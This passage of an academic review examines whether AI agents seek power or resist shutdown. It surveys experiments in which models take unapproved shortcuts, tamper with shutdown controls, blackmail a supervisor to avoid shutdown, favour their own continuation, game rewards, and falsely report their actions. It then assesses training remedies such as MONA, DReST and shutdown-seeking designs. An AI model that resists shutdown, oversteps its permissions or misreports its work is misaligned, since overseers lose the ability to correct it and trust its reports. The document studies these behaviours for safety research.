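Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied usefulness more directly. Their agents did seven kinds of office and computing work, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to run out of money, and the agent could take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent's machine was due for removal, and the agent could tamper with the controls to keep the machine running. Several shortcuts involved taking resources or avoiding a shutdown, though not every shortcut gained power.

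Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official procedure worked, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure couldn't finish the task, the number rose to 37.

In two other versions, the rules allowed the shortcut, which helped with the task in one and was useless in the other. The agents took it in about 17 of 210 runs when it helped and 1 of 210 when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. So the agents rarely took power they couldn't use, even when they were allowed to.

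Raising the stakes in the instructions had almost no effect. Telling the agents that success was critical left the rate unchanged, and adding existential language lowered it by half a percentage point. This is some evidence against copying as the main explanation here, because dramatic language makes the situation more like a story about a machine fighting for its life and so should have raised the rate. We would also expect this result from a planner that aims only to finish the task, since stronger words don't make the shortcut more useful.

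A network could still have learned a habit of trying the official route first and then whatever else completes the task, without predicting much. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review confirmed as task-directed shortcuts, the agent had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and his colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

Agents can also seek access when nothing threatens their survival. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the test was scored, and that some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. If this is right, the agents sought access to get a better score rather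 than to avoid being shut down. A defender of premise 1 could reply that the agents expected the scoring system to disqualify them, which threatened their goal.

### Patterns copied from human writing

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a classic model of agents competing for food on a grid. Agents use energy whether they move or stand still, and they die if they run out. They can collect energy, share it, or kill other agents to take theirs. Their instructions include these rules but no directive to survive.

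In one experiment, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%. The two Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so GPT-4o may have attacked in only five trials.

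Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They interpreted GPT-4o's drop as a sign of a genuine survival instinct. Copying explains the drop at least as well, because the added sentence changed the description of the scene but not the agents' energy or what happened when it ran out.

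In another experiment, the researchers told the agents to fetch a treasure and sometimes put poison in the way. GPT-4o followed the instruction every time on the safe route but in only 33.3% of trials on the poisoned one. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead. On the poisoned route these three averaged fewer than 7 steps towards the treasure, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, so they may well have died before reaching it. If so, an agent that cared only about the treasure had nothing to gain by walking into the poison, and GPT-4o's reluctance isn't good evidence that it put survival above the task.

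Masumori and Ikegami argue that the models learned these tendencies from human writing, which contains a lot of reasoning about survival. This is plausible, and the prompt made such language more likely by asking each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". But their experiments didn't vary the training text. Researchers could test the idea by training two models that differ only in how many stories about survival are in their training data.

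If models do copy these patterns, they have a trace of past threats, like the one a squirrel inherits. The threats happened to people, and the models learned the response from what people wrote. A model could then seek power without experiencing danger itself or having much foresight, though it may also have copied how people reason about the future.

Copying could also explain behaviour that doesn't help the model itself. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a human tendency to protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Self-preservation isn't an obvious explanation, because a model doesn't keep itself running by protecting another.

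Experiments that put a model in a dramatic situation are especially hard to interpret. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes one by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that models in this study's scenarios could preserve their goals only by taking harmful action. It concludes that the evidence so far isn't enough to tell whether models preserve themselves as a means to a goal or the scenario triggers some simpler behaviour.

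### More room to reason

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same test scores twice, once in the role of the old system and once as the new one. The researchers counted how often a model opposed the replacement as the old system but recommended it as the new one.

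Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because in a follow-up test Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with weaker scores.

More reasoning reduced the bias. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed it in 69.8% of scenarios at the low reasoning setting, 54.8% at medium and 37.9% at high. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 85.6% with reasoning turned off and 41.6% with it on. If foresight caused the bias, we might expect more reasoning to increase it. The bias looks more like a quick response to the role, and reasoning seems to partly correct that response.

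But the models weren't protecting themselves in any practical sense, because their recommendations had no effect on what happened to them. In Palisade's test, models had a reason to stay on, and the three most capable models resisted shutdown most. Repeating that test with the same model at several reasoning settings would be useful. Reasoning may reduce self-protection when self-protection serves no purpose and increase it when it helps with a task, as we would expect if the models were planning.

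A model that can reason at greater length may also be more likely to notice that it is in a test. When Migliarini and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%. The version without extended reasoning didn't improve. The drop is only suggestive, because the reasoning version's usual rate varied by about 15 points between runs.

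The bias also depended on the description of the new system. Calling it a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the bias by 8.7 points in the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B and by 16.5 points in the reasoning version. A model copying human loyalties might respond this way, but so might a planner that pursues a goal and expects a fine-tuned version of itself to pursue the same one.

### When power becomes an end

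Alexander Turner has also described how training could lead an AI to value power for itself, not only as a means to other goals. People will train AI systems to complete tasks on their own, and many tasks require getting money, computing time or access to other machines. The AI gets these things, completes the task and receives a reward. Over thousands of such tasks, training may strengthen a general tendency to gain power, which then operates even when a task doesn't call for it.

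The can-collecting robot values its charger only because of the cans it can collect after charging. If the cans disappear and the robot no longer learns, it will keep returning to the charger. A language model's weights also usually stay fixed while people use it, so a tendency that was useful in training can persist where it no longer helps.

Turner's mild example is an AI that reserves a little more computing time than it needs, just in case. In a more serious example, the AI spends money to run a copy of itself elsewhere in case something happens to the original. The AI doesn't need a secret long-term goal to do this, and it may explain the copy as a way to serve its user better. Carlsmith set aside this route to power-seeking. It also falls outside the motivational sense used here, because power would be the agent's goal and not a means to one.

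Turner compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Agreeing with users earns approval on many tasks, so training may reinforce agreement in general. He predicts that agents will be easier to steer towards gaining power than towards other goals, and that they will seek power in situations unlike their training, but without any larger plan.

The weak point is the step from frequent reward to valuing power for itself, because training could equally teach a model to get resources when a task needs them and leave them alone otherwise. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' test included a reasonable check on this, a version in which the shortcut was allowed but useless. Models took the shortcut in only about 1 run in 210, which is evidence against a strong general tendency in those ten models to value power for itself. It is weaker evidence about Turner's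 mild example, because the tasks were short and the test didn't measure whether an agent reserved slightly more than it needed.

The two kinds of motive are also hard to separate during training. An AI that wants computing time for its user and one that wants it for itself both reserve the time and complete the task, so a reward that depends only on the result reinforces both motives.

### What visible reasoning can prove

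Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. When a model writes that shutting down now would leave its answers unsubmitted, it has correctly predicted something that hasn't happened, which is good evidence that it is capable of some foresight. The written reasoning is weaker evidence that the prediction caused the action, because the action may already be determined before the model writes a reason for it.

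In the replacement test, biased models often objected to switching costs that weren't in the scenario when they played the old system, but dismissed those costs when they played the new one. The costs therefore can't fully explain the models' recommendations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found false claims in some agents' final reports. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro modified the cost controls, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them.

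The lack of a stated reason doesn't prove a lack of foresight either. In the software-repair tests by Biyani and colleagues, 52.1% of the non-compliant responses gave no reason for continuing. The Sokoban network planned its moves without writing anything, and a language model might also plan some of its actions internally.

Visible reasoning is most useful as a source of explanations to test. Google DeepMind's researchers found that Gemini's reasoning often mentioned the unfinished maths task. When they changed the instructions so that the task no longer conflicted with shutdown, the resistance stopped. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance warning, and 89% of the smaller number with one, Gemini also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. A model that treats shutdown as a puzzle may be planning carefully without believing that anything threatens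 it.

A more direct test would edit the model's reasoning. A researcher could stop the model just before it acts, replace its written prediction that shutdown will interrupt the task with a statement that its answers are already saved, and let it continue. If the model then accepts the shutdown, the prediction probably influenced its choice. If it still tampers with the shutdown file, the cause is more likely a habit, a copied pattern, or planning that never appeared in the text.

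## Training that removes foresight or the experience of threats

The coffee robot learned to disable its off-switch because it gave weight to later reward, earned more by staying on, and made fewer cups of coffee in training when people switched it off. If power-seeking needs all three conditions, engineers should be able to prevent it by removing any one of them. Several training methods are in effect attempts to do this. They change what the agent gains by acting on its predictions, but they don't remove foresight itself, since a large network may learn to predict events whatever reward it gets.

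### Removing regard for later reward

A robot trained with a γ of 0 doesn't learn to disable the switch, but it doesn't learn much else either. If the kitchen is ten steps away, the first nine steps earn no reward, so a robot trained only on immediate reward doesn't learn to prefer them to standing still.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety of myopia without this cost. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores each action by how useful it seems likely to be later on. Training then maximises this sum for the current step and ignores any reward that arrives afterwards:

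immediate reward + overseer's approval

Suppose the overseer gives the coffee robot a score of 0.9 for setting off down the corridor and 0 for pressing a button that seems to have nothing to do with coffee, so the robot sets off. The overseer doesn't need to know that the button disables the off-switch, as long as she sees no reason for the robot to press it. Under ordinary training, the robot could discover that pressing the button leads to more reward, and she might never find out why it kept pressing it.

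The experiments concern reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. One experiment resembles the off-switch problem. An agent on a grid gets 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can block the camera with a box, which keeps the episode going, and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the other takes 30, the agent earns 0.9 from the first and 1.7 from the second.

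An agent optimised over many steps blocked the camera, while the MONA agent, optimised over one step, pushed in a single box and stopped. Farquhar and colleagues computed both policies by value iteration, as Harris did for his mazes, so the calculation included everything needed to predict what blocking the camera would achieve. Removing the weight on later reward was still enough to prevent the blocking. However, the test favoured MONA, because the approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

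The other two experiments trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. The MONA model got a lower score in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

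In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

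These experiments demonstrate well that an agent trained on one step at a time won't learn to set up a later reward. They also show how easily the later reward can affect training again. In one version of the loan task, a frozen model made the loan decision from the rewritten text, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the rewriting. The rewriting model went back to signalling nationality through its tone.

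The coffee robot would have the same problem. If the overseer replaced her judgement with a simulation of the rest of the trip, pressing the button would get an approval of 0.95 and going would get 0.9, so the robot would press the button even though its own γ is 0. MONA therefore makes the overseer, instead of the learner, responsible for considering later reward. It works only if she judges plans by whether they make sense to her, without seeing how they turn out.

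MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers to the tests. The agent still has an incentive to make its present action look good to the overseer. A language model may also have already learned farsighted habits from text or earlier training. MONA doesn't reward these habits, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee their absence.

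MONA also limits a system's ability. AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by how sensible they seemed would have discouraged it. The researchers present MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer check, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

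### When selection restores the long view

A developer who sets γ to 0 may still not get a myopic agent. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. On each step it cooperates or defects, without being able to observe what it did before:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
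|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A myopic agent should therefore defect every time and get −1/2 per step, although it would get 0 if it always cooperated. Cooperating has the same structure as pressing the coffee robot's button, because the agent gives up some reward now to be in a better position afterwards, but here it has nothing to do with power.

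Simple learners with a γ of 0 almost always defected, which is the correct behavior for that setting. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had a γ of 0 and the same rewards. In large populations with short intervals, the learners often learned to cooperate.

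Selection can produce this result because it acts on the reward a learner has received, whatever the learner was trying to maximise. A learner that happens to cooperate for a while builds up a better position, scores higher and gets copied. The effect appeared even when selection took place after every step, before cooperating on that step could raise the learner's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards at any given moment and selection favours them.

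The same correlation can mislead a myopic learner even without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learner with γ = 0 that explored on one step in ten kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It mostly repeats its last action, so defection usually follows defection, for a reward of −1/2, and cooperation usually follows cooperation, for a reward of 0. Its value estimates for the two actions then stay close together, and it never settles on defecting.

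A company could run a hundred myopic coffee robots and replace those that deliver the fewest cups with copies of those that deliver the most. A robot that presses the button by chance, or because of a quirk in its starting values, loses no cups to the switch. The company will tend to copy it, so the habit can spread without any robot learning that pressing leads to more deliveries. Each robot's own training still discourages pressing, so whether the habit spreads depends on whether selection is strong enough to overcome that training. A developer who trains several models myopically and releases the one that finishes the most long tasks applies a weak form of the same selection.

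As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. In the office, a robot that disabled a switch would be in another building on the next step. Moving the learners reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, although with ten learners and selection after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

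In a more realistic simulation of a news site, showing people articles on a topic made them more interested in it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and swapping environments didn't prevent this. So a γ of 0 in one part of the training process isn't enough to show that the finished agent will behave myopically.

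### Removing the preference for lasting longer

A different approach lets later reward influence the agent's choices but stops it from having a preference about how long it runs. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call a complete run from start to shutdown a trajectory. They want an agent that prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. They define preference purely by choice, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. They measure an agent's neutrality by how randomly it chooses between the available lengths.

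Their training method, called DReST, gives the agent a series of runs in the same environment and reduces the reward for lengths it has already chosen often. In their gridworlds the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Its reward for a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current run, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, and k is the number of lengths available. The coin is worth c, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.9 in the experiments.

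Suppose the agent can choose a short or a long run and always collects the best coins for the length it chose, so that c/m is 1. The reward for the first run is 0.9⁰ = 1. If the second run has the same length, N is 1 and the reward is 0.9^0.5, or about 0.949. If it has the other length, N is 0 and the reward is 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.054.

| Choice over two runs | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 1.949 |
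| Toss a fair coin before each run | 2.001 |
| Always alternate | 2.054 |

Alternating between lengths would earn the most, but the researchers prevent it by ensuring that the agent can't observe or remember which lengths it chose earlier in the series. Without that memory, the agent does best by choosing each length with equal probability. The method therefore requires the agent to forget its own choices, but not any threat.

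In the main gridworld, shutdown came after four steps unless the agent pressed the button, which delayed it by another four. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ten agents trained with ordinary rewards pressed the button almost every time. Ten DReST agents pressed it about half the time and collected the best coin within reach in either case. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 on neutrality, where the maximum is 1, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary agents. On "usefulness", the share of the available coins collected given the length of the run, they scored 0.90, compared with 0.94 for the ordinary agents. All these agents used lookup tables, so DReST can remove a simple learner's tendency to delay shutdown even when the learner has experienced shutdown thousands of times and has a γ of 0.95.

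### From random choice to accepting shutdown

Thornley and colleagues address the worry that an agent is unsafe if it chooses at random whether to delay its shutdown. They reply that the agent can pick the exact length of its run in the gridworld, while in the wider world its actions only change the odds of being shut down at various times. There, they want an agent that never gives up anything it values to change those odds.

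They need further assumptions to get from random choice to this behaviour. One is that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make either more likely. They compare an agent that violates this to a person who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to have the coin biased. They also assume that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another that is available, and picks at random among the rest. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that the lack of preference between lengths, together with other conditions of this kind, implies the stronger form of neutrality.

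A neutral agent compares its options separately for each run length and ignores how they change the chance of each length. Suppose people either switch the coffee robot off in the corridor or leave it on until evening, and the disabling button usually works but sometimes fails. If they switch the robot off in the corridor, no coffee arrives whether or not it pressed the button. If they leave it on, going straight to the desk is worth 1 and pressing first is worth 0.95, because the coffee comes a step later. Pressing is never better for a given length, so the neutral robot goes straight to the desk. An ordinary robot presses if γ is high enough (above 1 − p for a button that never fails, and somewhat higher for this one), because it values the better odds of staying on.

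The example works only if pressing the button has a drawback for the robot. If the button lay on the robot's route and took no extra time to press, a neutral robot would have no reason to avoid it and might press it on some trips. If disabling the switch also opened a shortcut to the desk, the robot would have a reason to press the button. Thornley and colleagues therefore also assume that resisting shutdown always has a drawback: for every way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that it likes at least as much at every possible length and more at some length. This is generally plausible because resisting usually takes time and effort, but it's a claim about the environment, so training can't make it true. They describe the argument as somewhat speculative.

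Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the method on neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. DReST agents trained on hundreds of gridworlds stayed fairly neutral in new ones, scoring about 0.75, and collected 11% or 18% more of the available coins than ordinary agents, depending on the algorithm. The ordinary agents had done better in the training gridworlds, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising particular layouts.

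The same project trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on written choices between a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen gave the long runs an average probability of 99.5%. Afterwards it gave them 48.7% and almost never chose a bad option.

A second test was more relevant to shutdown. The models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at every run length, a trade that would raise their average score overall. Neither model had trained on choices like this. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the average probability of making the trade fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The trade had been the most likely choice on more than half the prompts for each model, which fell to 1% or fewer afterwards.

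This is encouraging because the models were trained only to choose randomly between lengths, yet they also became less willing to give something up for a longer run. But if Qwen sampled its answers from these probabilities, it would still give something up to delay shutdown about three times in ten. Llama also became reluctant to affect shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length, so it had learned something cruder than neutrality. These were single multiple-choice questions, and a model working on a real task for hours would have many more chances to resist shutdown.

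The method also has the drawback that neutral agents can collect less. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by Thorstad, compares a neutral agent to someone who argues against paying taxes because he'd rather have kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. He ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as a neutral agent ignores the fact that it can get a longer run. If the best coin is worth 1 in a short run and 100 in a long one, an agent that presses the button collects 100, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score for "usefulness", because the measure compares it only with other agents on runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, and Cullen and colleagues plan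 to test this.

Neutrality also limits only one form of power-seeking. The coffee robot's four-cup tray helps it on both short and long runs, so a neutral robot would still seek the tray. The online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* raises the more worrying case of an agent that starts other agents to help with its task. If this improves its results at every run length, neutrality does not discourage the practice. DReST might therefore produce an agent that accepts shutdown but still gathers resources as the Bit Universe agent did.

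### Keeping threats out of training

The Q-learner from the office where nobody used the switch never learned to press the button. An engineer could therefore prevent the habit by making sure nobody switches a robot off during training. This works if the robot uses a lookup table and stops learning after training, because the table then contains only the values that training put there.

Removing the experience of threats from training does nothing to stop a planner, which can learn about the switch from a notice on the wall. The equivalent would be to give the planner a model in which shutdown is impossible. The planning robot would then value going at 1 and pressing at 0.95, so it would leave the button alone. Thornley and colleagues point out that an agent might discover that such a belief is false, or that the belief might lead it to other false beliefs and make it less capable. The coffee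 robot would start pressing once it believed there was more than a small chance of being switched off, and watching someone switch off another robot might be enough to convince it. A language model would be even harder to keep ignorant, because its training text contains many descriptions of people turning off machines.

Krakovna and Kramár argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) that a large network might also resist a shutdown unlike anything it met in training, even if it doesn't plan. They assume that training could equally well leave an agent with any reward function that fits its good behaviour in training, and then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Like Turner, they swap rewards, here between being off and some state that the agent could keep returning to. If γ is high enough, the swap turns a function that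 favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. The new function fits the agent's training behaviour equally well because the agent visited neither state in training. The more states the agent could keep returning to, the less likely it is to accept shutdown.

Thorstad objects that real networks apply what they have learned to new situations. In his example, a person who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even though she has never seen one and could do many other things with it. A model that has learned to honour requests in general will probably honour a new kind of shutdown request too. This is a good objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely. But it is also a reason not to leave shutdown out of training, because a model that has never seen a shutdown request has only its other habits to go on. If it has learned to get past whatever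 stops it from finishing a task, it may do the same with an off switch.

Removing threats from training also makes the robot less competent, because people want it to avoid most threats. A robot that has never met stairs or a flat battery in training won't have learned to stay away from stairs or to recharge in time. Engineers would have to leave in the dangers they want the robot to avoid and remove only the ones they want it to accept. A robot that stores what it learns in a table can keep the two kinds separate, but a network that has learned to protect itself from stairs, flat batteries and closing doors may treat a person reaching for its switch as another such danger.

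Thorstad is sympathetic to the opposite policy of including many shutdown requests in training. Whether that helps depends on how the learner updates after each request, just as the update rule determined whether the interrupted robots ignored the button or disabled it. If the agent loses its reward whenever it is shut down, more shutdowns will teach it to resist.

### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, so that being switched off achieves its goal instead of threatening it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but will shut down instead of working. To prevent this, Goldstein and Robinson would put a barrier in front of the off-switch and remove it once the agent has done something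 useful.

They also want the barrier to act as a tripwire. If people worry that an AI will learn to hack, they can lock its shutdown button in a safe that opens only to someone who can break the code. An AI that can't hack has to earn its shutdown by working. One that learns to hack will open the safe and switch itself off, so it no longer poses a danger. Another advantage is that the goal has an end. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might keep gathering resources to make sure it had counted correctly, but one that has shut down can't do anything more.

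The main objection is that such an agent has a reason to make people shut it down. Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 1 for being off, its γ is 0.95, and the office manager switches it off after ten steps of useful work. Working is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If pouring coffee over the manager has more than a 60% chance of making her switch it off at once, pouring is the better choice. A more capable agent could threaten something much worse. Thornley and colleagues add that it might do serious harm to make sure nobody could ever turn it back on.

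Goldstein and Robinson don't think the problem is so serious. They argue that an agent that tried to overpower people first would risk being stopped, so it would do better to try to shut down directly, and that people who noticed a dangerous attempt could let the agent shut down. That might end the immediate danger, but during training it would also reward the agent for being dangerous, and a trial-and-error learner would become more likely to do the same thing again.

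The locked safe also leaves the agent some reasons to seek power. An agent that wants to be off doesn't need a long life, but it can use anything that helps it reach the button, such as computing time, passwords or someone who can be persuaded to open the safe. The designers rely on this when they use the safe as a tripwire, since they expect the agent to use any new ability to get inside. They also need the agent to have learned the right goal. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an AI trained to press a shutdown button might come to value pressing the button rather than being shut down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button from the power supply so it could keep pressing.
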